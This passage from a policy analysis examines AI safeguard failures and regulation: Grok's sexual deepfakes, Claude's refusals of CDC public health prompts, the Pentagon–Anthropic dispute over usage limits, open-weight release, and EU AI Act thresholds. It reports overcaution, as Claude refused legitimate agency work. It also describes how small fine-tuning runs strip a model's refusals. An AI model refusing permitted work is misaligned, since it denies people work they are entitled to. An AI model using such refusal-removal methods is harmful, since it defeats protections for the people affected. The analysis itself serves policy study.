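No outside company had weakened Grok's safeguards. xAI and X knew what the product was and could see the requests, whereas a foundation model developer can often say that it doesn't know how others will use its model. They could have trained Grok to decline the requests, checked each picture before posting it or suspended the accounts that asked. By 15 January X had confirmed measures against editing people's pictures into explicit ones, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. This was about three weeks after the start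 of the period AI Forensics studied, so X could probably have acted before the feature spread.

Vergnolle's article gives several reasons to doubt the group's preparation. Internal documents indicate that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X has published three annual reports under it. None assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined how the companies and their systems fit together and concluded that the reports should have covered Grok, either as part of X or as a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate service. Vergnolle advocates firm enforcement of the Act, but anyone can check the reports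 for mentions of Grok.

Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the group seems to have contributed to the harm, much like the developer of the unfiltered chatbot in BSR's example. One could also argue that the group caused the harm, since its own system made and posted the picture and the user supplied only a sentence. But the picture would not exist without that sentence, so contribution seems the safer reading. It is hard to see the group as merely linked to the harm, because users got the pictures with a plain request and the company had promoted a "spicy mode" for Grok.

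X publicly places responsibility on users. Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe* reports that X says it removes illegal content and suspends offending accounts, and that anyone who makes unlawful images with Grok will face consequences. Musk accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. Punishing users is reasonable, but under the Principles it doesn't remove the responsibility of the company that generated the images for them.

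### What regulators did about Grok

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It welcomed X's new restrictions but continued its investigation. The UK's data protection regulator opened its own investigation, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act.

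Nine months later, Ofcom had made no findings. According to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, Ofcom has narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. It set aside questions about children seeing pornography after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts open age-restricted material. Ofcom says this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it will issue provisional findings, and X can respond before a final decision.

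Ofcom has clear powers to act against X partly because the pictures appeared on a social network. UK law treats AI-generated content that users share there like any other post, as Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains. The law doesn't cover a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, doesn't search several websites and can't generate pornography. Ofcom has warned that its powers over standalone chatbots are limited, even over those that can produce sexual deepfakes, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. It could therefore find it much harder to act if somebody made the same picture in a private chat and kept it private.

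The people in the pictures have had little remedy so far. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to make advertisers and payment companies withdraw from the platform, or internet providers block it. Neither measure compensates a woman whose picture Grok altered, and she would have to seek compensation through the courts. Plaintiffs suing xAI allege that it left out industry-standard guardrails, and xAI is also accused of training Grok on child sexual abuse material, but neither allegation has been proven.

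### A health agency with the wrong version of Claude

A smaller failure came from safeguards that were too strict. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic had a version with looser limits for national security users, but the CDC didn't have it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, mentions the incident because government lawyers cited it repeatedly.

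Anthropic designed the safeguard for the general public, but the deployer was an organisation whose job is to study diseases. This matches the results on protein design, in which recent Claude models refused many harmless requests about biology. The court's summary doesn't include the prompts, so it is impossible to tell how many of the refusals were mistakes by the public version's standards. Some may have been correct refusals of questions that Anthropic would want only a body like the CDC to ask.

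Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with partner companies and the government to give the CDC access suited to its expertise. In an email from the contract negotiations that followed, Anthropic described the issue as almost resolved. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no sign that the agency thought the limits malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

A limit is much less of a problem if one customer can get it changed than if nobody can. But the CDC is a federal agency that can contact the developer directly, while a district hospital with the same need that uses Claude through a software reseller has no direct contact.

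The right at stake is the right to health, though nobody has shown that the refusals harmed a patient. Without evidence of such harm, the UN's test cannot be applied. If the refusals had delayed the response to an outbreak, Anthropic might have contributed to the resulting harm, depending on whether it should have foreseen that health agencies would use the public version.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's last two limits

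US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partner companies' platforms.

Safeguards in the public version of Claude can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. The equivalent in Claude Gov only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model once it is in place, so it has given up the monitoring and control that developers normally have over a hosted model, even though the weights are not public. The remaining safeguards are whatever Anthropic trained into the model and the usage policy, which Lin describes as "a purely contractual limit".

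Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

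Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented both limits as judgements about how the models behave and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

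The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company should not hold a veto over military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them. Michael's complaint was more practical. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, and a commander can't plan around a call that might end in a refusal. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press coverage Anthropic put in the record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic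 had no objection to that use.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later observed that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two different laws.

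### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on 25 September.

| Question | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
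|---|---|---|
| Which law did the Pentagon use? | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person", whatever the motive |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, the Pentagon excluded it for refusing an essential contract term |
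| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, the government acted first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
| What follows? | The designation is unlawful, and so is the ban on contractors | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts |

Both rulings can stand because the laws differ, as the D.C. Circuit said. But the judges also had different understandings of what Anthropic can do to a model.

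In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it couldn't, which the government didn't rebut. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic could deliver a secretly corrupted update. Lin noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it, and that the government hadn't explained in the record why those tests would miss the problem. The government also conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The remaining question was whether Anthropic could be trusted, and Lin concluded that the government's real motive was to punish criticism.

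The D.C. Circuit's majority did not need to find secret manipulation, because the 2018 law covers technology whose function somebody might manipulate, and Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" and accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that intentions are irrelevant under the law. Because Anthropic could build its contract terms into the next model's training, the majority said, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude would not respond when needed. The majority also pointed to tasks that Claude had already declined for government users, which probably include the CDC's.

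Lin and Katsas can both be right about the technology. Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it decides what the next one will refuse. The tests with student network defenders also give some basis for the fear of unexpected refusals. Testing before use would catch many such refusals, but only those that the testers think to provoke. This problem arises with every developer that trains its models to refuse anything, but the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, explained the difference by citing an increasingly hostile posture in the negotiations and a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

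Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, wrote that Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former national security officials, including the former intelligence director Avril Haines, argued more broadly that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. The officials predict that developers will respond by setting fewer limits. This is unconfirmed but plausible, given that Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars.

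Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

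### Whose rights the two limits protect

Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were good. Mass surveillance threatens privacy, and a weapon that selects the wrong target can kill someone. Under the UN's Guiding Principles, the state has a duty to protect people from such harms, but in this case the state was also the customer that wanted those limits removed.

The "all lawful uses" clause makes national law the only limit, whereas under the Principles a company should respect rights even where national law demands less. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he says that surveillance law is outdated. The Pentagon replies that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how a country defends itself. This is also a serious argument, since voters can't remove an executive who sets the wrong limits. The Principles don't fully settle the matter. Under them,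 a company should avoid involvement in harm, which it can do by declining to sell, but they don't specify how far it may control what a government does with a product after buying it. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy elsewhere, a freedom the two sides hardly disputed.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance is also narrower than a human rights standard would be. It protects Americans, but the same policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The right to privacy doesn't depend on nationality, but this safeguard protects people outside the United States less than people inside it.

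If the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance, the state would cause the harm, though Anthropic's responsibility is less clear. A supplier whose customer breaks an explicit ban seems only linked to the harm, but Anthropic knows that it couldn't detect a breach, and a ban that nobody can check is weak due diligence. Signing the Pentagon's clause would have put the company in a worse position, because Amodei had already written that Claude was unsafe for these two uses, and Anthropic could hardly have claimed later that it didn't know. A supplier that never examined the question would have left no such record, but the UN's criteria also count what a company should have known.

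No one has shown that the Pentagon used Claude for either purpose. If it did, the people under surveillance would probably never find out, so they couldn't seek a remedy. The lawsuits don't directly help them, because both concern Anthropic's contracts, reputation and freedom of speech. Only outsiders raised their interests in the Washington case, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which filed a joint brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

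### How far single cases go

One well-documented case is enough to prove that harm can occur in a particular way. The Grok case shows that safeguards can be inadequate even when the model and the product belong to the same corporate group. The CDC's refused prompts show that a setting meant for the public can hinder a public agency. The Pentagon's designation shows that a powerful enough customer can penalise a developer for a limit the customer dislikes.

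These cases don't show how often such harms happen. Calculating a rate would require knowing, for example, how many image requests Grok received and how many it declined, or how many health agencies use a public version of a chatbot without trouble. If Grok had handled 100,000 requests to alter photographs of people, a figure like 23,000 images would suggest that people used it largely for abuse. If it had handled 100 million, the same figure would suggest that misuse was rare as a share of requests but still enormous in scale, and the harm to each child would be just as bad.

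The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Researchers could study Grok because it posted its pictures publicly. The CDC's problem became public because government lawyers used it in a lawsuit, and the emails between Amodei and Michael are public for the same reason. Somebody who trains a downloaded image model on a classmate's photographs has no contract with the developer and leaves no posts for researchers to collect, so the case may become known only if the victim finds the pictures or the police seize the computer. Collections of cases will therefore tend to overstate the share of harm that involves large companies and hosted models.

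Regulators are better placed than researchers to obtain the missing figures for total requests. Ofcom says it has used its formal powers to gather extensive information from X. If its final decision includes how many requests Grok received and blocked before and after the January restrictions, those figures would show how much the restrictions achieved.

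## How law and guidance match safeguards to the type of release

X could restrict Grok's image editing within weeks because its corporate group still controlled the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so lawmakers and advisers have to consider how a developer releases a model as well as what it can do.

### Repairs after release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, and this protected every user at once, including people who had never heard of the problem. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss, whose larger version later reached more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI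 could have published a corrected model, but everyone running an old copy would have had to hear about it and choose to switch.

An open-weight developer therefore has the most reason to build in strong protection before release. But it is also badly placed to choose that protection, because open-weight models serve the widest range of uses and the developer can't adjust the limits in existing copies when a hospital or a novelist complains that they are too strict. Strict refusals mostly affect people who use the model as supplied, since anyone who wants abusive material can download an altered copy. A small charity could also download an altered copy, but it would probably lose the refusals it wanted along with the ones that got in its way.

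The best safeguards for open weights, such as leaving hazardous biology out of the training data, still work after the model is modified and do little to reduce its usefulness to ordinary users. For harms that such safeguards can't prevent, the developer's main decision is whether to publish the weights.

The table compares five types of release, two of which are compromises between hosting a model and publishing it.

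| Type of release | Safeguards that survive a determined user | Who can repair a failure | What the developer must settle before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Nearly all, though users may find ways around some | The developer, for every customer at once | The default limits and how customers can get them changed |
| Hosted model with fine-tuning service | Filters, monitoring and terms of use, but not always refusals | The developer, which can withdraw a customer's copy | Which training data and test results it will reject |
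| Partly hosted model | Monitoring, and any safeguard in the part the developer keeps | The developer, unless somebody rebuilds the missing part | Which part to keep and how hard it would be to rebuild |
| Weights for approved recipients | Contract terms, and the absence of knowledge the model never learned | Each recipient, under pressure from the developer | Who qualifies and what to do after a leak |
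| Open-weight model | Little except the absence of knowledge the model never learned | Whoever runs each copy | The training data, tests of altered copies and whether to publish |

### Stages, gates and partial hosting

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, but a developer can delay it with a staged release. The developer first offers limited access, watches for uses it didn't expect, and changes its safeguards or plans before it publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues list staged release among the main technical measures for open-weight models.

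A trial period reveals common faults much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a model encourages self-harm once in every million conversations. A trial of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including such a case, while a trial of 3 million has about a 95% chance. A billion conversations with the published model would include about a thousand cases. Even when a case occurs during the trial, it reveals the fault only if somebody notices it.

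Longer trials would help find rare faults but reveal little about tampering, because people who use a hosted version can't change its weights to remove its refusals. The developer has to test altered copies itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also has to decide when to end the trial, and a rival's release may tempt it to stop early. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro within about a month of introducing it, which left outsiders little time to find faults while Moonshot could still fix them for everyone.

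Gated access means the developer approves each user. Anthropic does this with its most capable hacking models through Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use them to find and fix security flaws. The Next Web describes the project as Anthropic's alternative to publishing weights. Because the models stay on servers that Anthropic or its partners control, Anthropic can end an organisation's access. But gated access, like verified access, may shut out small organisations.

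A developer could instead give the weights only to approved recipients. This lets a hospital run the model on its own machines, but a single leak would turn the release into an open one. Suppose 500 organisations hold the weights and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of no leak that year is 0.995^500, or about 8%. With ten recipients it is about 95%. Gating weights therefore works much better for a small research group than for a general market.

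In partial hosting, a developer publishes most of a model and keeps a piece, such as the last few layers, on its own servers. Users would have to contact the developer to run the complete model, so the developer could monitor use and withdraw the hosted piece. But someone with the published part might train a replacement for the hosted piece on the complete model's answers. Partial hosting also removes much of the reason for choosing open weights. Z Corp wanted to keep its meetings on its own machines, but part of the processing would happen on the developer's servers.

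### Advice for developers

BSR recommends that developers treat how they release a model as a decision that affects human rights. It suggests releasing models in phases and screening downstream developers who want access, using the results of human rights checks to decide who gets it. It also cites Meta's guide for its Llama models as an example of the written guidance developers should provide.

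This advice suits hosted models and gated weights better than open weights. AI Lab X can refuse to supply a surveillance company that applies for access to Matrix-1, but it has nobody to screen if anyone can download the weights. Written guidance works with every type of release, but only for people who want to follow it. A developer that hosts its model can cut off a customer that ignores the guidance. With open weights, the guidance mainly helps companies like SoftCo, which could use it to learn that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals.

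BSR refers developers of open models to a guide by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. According to Casper and colleagues' comparison of such frameworks, the guide covers all five groups of measures that they consider specific to open weights: selecting training data, making models harder to tamper with, testing altered copies, releasing in stages and tracing models after release. They also cite it for rules on acceptable use, documentation and incident reporting. They do not cite it for checking customers' identities or withdrawing a faulty model, which would make sense for a guide to open models because both measures depend on the developer keeping control.

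All of this advice is voluntary, and few tampering tests had been published by late 2025, which suggests that few developers had followed it fully.

### What the EU requires of model developers

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on how duties are divided along the chain. It calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and their developers "providers". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much computation its training took, because that task is too narrow.

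Providers must document how they built the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and data. The list does not include how well refusals work, which languages the developer tested them in or whether they survive fine-tuning. SoftCo could receive every item on the list and still not know that its own training might remove Matrix-1's refusals.

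The EU AI Act places stricter duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although the provider can contest this and the Commission can designate smaller models. Providers must test these models against deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

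The rules treat open weights differently below and above that level. A developer that publishes a model below it under a free licence, makes no money from it and discloses its weights, architecture and usage information doesn't have to prepare documentation for authorities or downstream developers. The Commission reasons that open models already provide transparency, but a small company can't work out a model's weaknesses from its weights. If Matrix-1 had taken 10^24 operations to train, SoftCo would have a legal right to documentation for a hosted version but might not for an open one.

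The exemption ends above 10^25 operations, which makes sense because publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it safer. But some of the duties are hard to carry out for models with open weights. A provider can report the incidents it hears about, but it has no accounts to monitor and can't correct copies on other people's computers, so it can do most of the useful work only before release.

### The Act in December 2026

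The EU has introduced the AI Act in steps. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for high-risk uses but added prohibitions and strengthened enforcement. The table shows the dates that matter most for safeguards.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
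| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for providers of models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
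| Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one group of questions covered safety, independent testing and how providers monitor models on the market, while another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* finds the requests more complicated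 than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggests.

How a company can answer the question about monitoring depends on how it released its model. A company that hosts its model can describe the accounts it closed and the patterns it looks for, while one that published the weights can describe little beyond download figures and public reports. If the Commission decided that a model with published weights was too dangerous, it could restrict further distribution in the EU, but people would keep the copies they had.

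The postponement leaves a gap for products. Suppose a company fine-tunes a foundation model to rank job applicants and the result favours men. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, but the duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027. Even then, they will generally cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launches a biased tool in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes might therefore avoid these duties for years, though laws against discrimination would still apply.

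The new ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes depends on what a system does, not on how much computation went into it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may sell, operate or use such systems in the EU, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems whose maker also built the underlying model and systems inside very large online platforms. Grok on X seems to fit both descriptions, so if the events of January happened again, one central regulator would have a specific prohibition to enforce.

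The ban will be much harder to enforce against somebody who runs an altered image model at home. The Commission has started with distribution, and on the first day of the ban it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop the spread of "nudification" apps. It did not ask Hugging Face, which has hosted many tools of this kind. The Commission has also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, that may determine whether the ban covers a downloadable add-on file, which does nothing until someone combines it with an image model.

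### The one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider under the Act. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for the computation used in the modification at one third of that used to train the original model. According to Freshfields, this is because a modification of that size probably changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk significantly. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk.

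The experiments on fine-tuning provide a way to test this rule. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Guo's team used 100 harmless examples to remove most of the refusals from a model with 8 billion weights. Suppose generously that each example was 500 tokens long and that the model went through the set ten times:

- Tokens processed: 100 × 500 × 10 = 500,000
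- Operations per token: 6 × 8 billion = 4.8 × 10^10
- Total: 500,000 × 4.8 × 10^10 = 2.4 × 10^16

A third of 10^23 is about 3.3 × 10^22, which is 1.4 million times as much. Reaching that threshold with this model would take almost 700 billion tokens of training, roughly the length of several million books. Even the longest attack in O'Brien's experiments, which used about 300 million tokens on a slightly smaller model, falls below the threshold by a factor of about 2,700.

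The rule misses practically everyone who removes a model's safeguards, whether by accident or on purpose, because the Commission set a high computation threshold so that companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. The Commission says the threshold will spare the vast majority of them. Computation is a reasonable guide to whether someone has built something close to a new model, so the rule would probably catch a company that continues training an open model on an enormous new collection of text.

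The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to the risk the modification creates. Removing the refusals of a model with systemic risk could raise that risk considerably, although it needs almost no computation. Computation is also an imperfect measure of how much a modification improves a model's abilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) discusses a study of techniques for improving finished models. Most of the techniques improved results more than using five times the original training computation would have, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of that computation. A modification at 1% would have to be 33 times larger to reach the threshold of about one third.

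Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because harmless and malicious modifications can use the same amount of computation. A limit low enough to cover the 100-example attack would also cover SoftCo, a student doing homework and nearly everyone else who fine-tunes a language model.

A company that modifies a model enough to cross the line takes on limited duties. The Commission says it has to document only its own changes and the new training data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes an exception for models with systemic risk, where the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties. For other models, even a company that does an enormous amount of new training has no duty as a model provider to check whether the refusals still work.

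The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission says it will always need to assess individual cases, so it could take a different view of someone who uses little computation to modify a model and publishes a dangerous version. But a company reading the guidelines today has no reason to expect that.

### Three ways to regulate modification

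Williams and colleagues set out three options for governments. They could impose duties directly on downstream developers, require the original developer to reduce the risk of later modification, or pass no new rules and rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. Governments can also combine these options.

Existing law has the advantage of placing no burden on people who do no harm. But a person who sues has to show who caused the injury, which is difficult when several parties have handled the model. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of a modified model causing concrete harm, and suggest that the difficulty of proving the connection may be one reason. Liability would work reasonably well against Z Corp, because the affected employee can identify it, but badly against an anonymous person who published an altered image model.

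Duties on the original developer apply to a small number of companies, which usually have money and expertise. For a hosted model with a fine-tuning service, this looks like the best of the three options. The developer can screen the training data and test each customer's copy, and the fine-tuning experiments show that such defences can work with modest resources. For open weights, the developer can only prepare the model more carefully or decide not to publish it, because it can't limit modifications made elsewhere. Williams and colleagues also warn that developers may become overly restrictive to protect themselves, which would add to the refusals that already obstruct legitimate users.

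Direct regulation of downstream developers puts the duty on whoever changes the model. Thousands of developers do this, from individuals to multinational corporations. A small company may not know enough about the original model to find the risks it has created, and if it worked through a hosted service, it may lack the access to fix them. Williams and colleagues would therefore regulate a downstream developer only if its changes probably create an unacceptable risk and regulation would meaningfully reduce that risk. A government could define this group by a specific measure, such as computation, or by a general one, such as having reason to believe that a change is dangerous. Specific measures are clearer, while general ones match the risk more closely but leave companies unsure whether the rules cover them.

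They recommend voluntary guidance for everyone, rules for original developers that cover the risk of modification, and narrow duties for downstream developers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Those duties could include testing the modified model for dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.

This combination seems sensible, but judging by the counts of altered models, the narrow duties might be better aimed at people who distribute these models at scale. Distributors have accounts, and a few accounts supply most of the downloads, while someone who modifies a model for private use is almost impossible to find. Requiring large distributors to state what they changed and test what the resulting model will do would cover much of the supply without applying to SoftCo or the student. It could push some distributors to less visible sites, and a government would have to exempt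 researchers who share altered models for legitimate study.

A rule can also target the purpose of a modification. When Williams and colleagues were writing, a British bill proposed making it an offence to possess or supply AI models optimised to produce child sexual abuse material. Such a rule needs no computation threshold, but it works only where the purpose is clear, and a general model without refusals has no single purpose.

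### Who owes the victim a remedy

Rules about prevention leave open what happens to a person after a safeguard fails. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a developer with adequate safeguards is usually only linked to a harm and owes no remedy, so the people harmed may have nobody to seek one from.

Suppose a developer filters sexual images out of its training data, tests what altered copies can do and then publishes an image model. A stranger trains a copy on such images and uploads it under a false name, and a pupil uses it to make a fake nude picture of a classmate. The pupil caused the harm and the stranger contributed to it. The developer is probably only linked to it, so it owes the classmate no remedy, while the stranger owes one but can't be found.

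BSR's proposal of a single contact for remedy fits the hosted chain well. The employee harmed by a false summary could complain to Z Corp, which has a contract with SoftCo, and SoftCo has one with AI Lab X. Each company can press the next for a correction, and AI Lab X can change the model. In the open chain these contracts don't exist. The only company the classmate could identify might be the platform that hosts the altered model. The platform could delete the model file, but that wouldn't remove the picture.

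Remedies can include an apology, compensation, help with recovery and a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. An open-weight developer can offer the first three, but it can't guarantee that nobody will misuse the copies already in circulation. BSR says that remedies often need courts, public bodies and charities as well as companies. For example, a British service that blocks intimate pictures of children helps a child without having to establish which model made the picture.

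Better methods for tracing where a model came from and how people use it could also help, but Casper and colleagues list these among the unsolved technical problems of open weights. They add that long chains of modification and redistribution, often across several countries, make it harder to decide who is accountable. Until such methods improve, a developer can make a remedy more likely by choosing a type of release that leaves a record.

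### The dispute over open weights

The debate over whether governments should restrict open weights intensified in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign for open models to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose abilities surprised Silicon Valley. Reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) adds that the administration was weighing sanctions on Chinese developers over alleged theft of American technology. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of Congress also proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. Such a switch is possible for a hosted model, but anyone running downloaded weights could remove it.

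On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter opposing premature restrictions. PPC Land counted 77 signatories three days later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270, including Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the letter's full text.

The letter makes an economic case first. Startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training their own, customers can keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and competition lowers prices.

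Its argument about safety is that many outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop protections, whereas a closed model may fail in ways nobody outside can detect. Research on safeguards supports the first part, since most of what scientists know about how fine-tuning weakens refusals comes from experiments on public weights. But flaws in open models are harder to repair than flaws in open-source software, where a programmer who finds one can usually publish a fix that works. Researchers have found many ways to weaken refusals in open models but no reliable way to prevent this, and even a perfect fix wouldn't reach old copies whose users chose not to update them.

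The letter also argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. Hugging Face's investigation of its own breach supports this, though verified access to hosted models might meet part of the need.

Supporters of openness often judge a release by the risk it adds to what people can already do with other models or a search engine, much as OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals. Each new release loosens this test by adding to what is already available, and the test cannot be used to assess a model whose dangerous abilities nobody has measured.

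The signatories acknowledge that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights, and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for a demonstrated harm can work for a hosted model because the developer can correct the model afterwards, but by then thousands of people may have downloaded an open model's weights.

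Anthropic did not sign. Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not address the real danger, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against companies that copy other developers' models on an industrial scale, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

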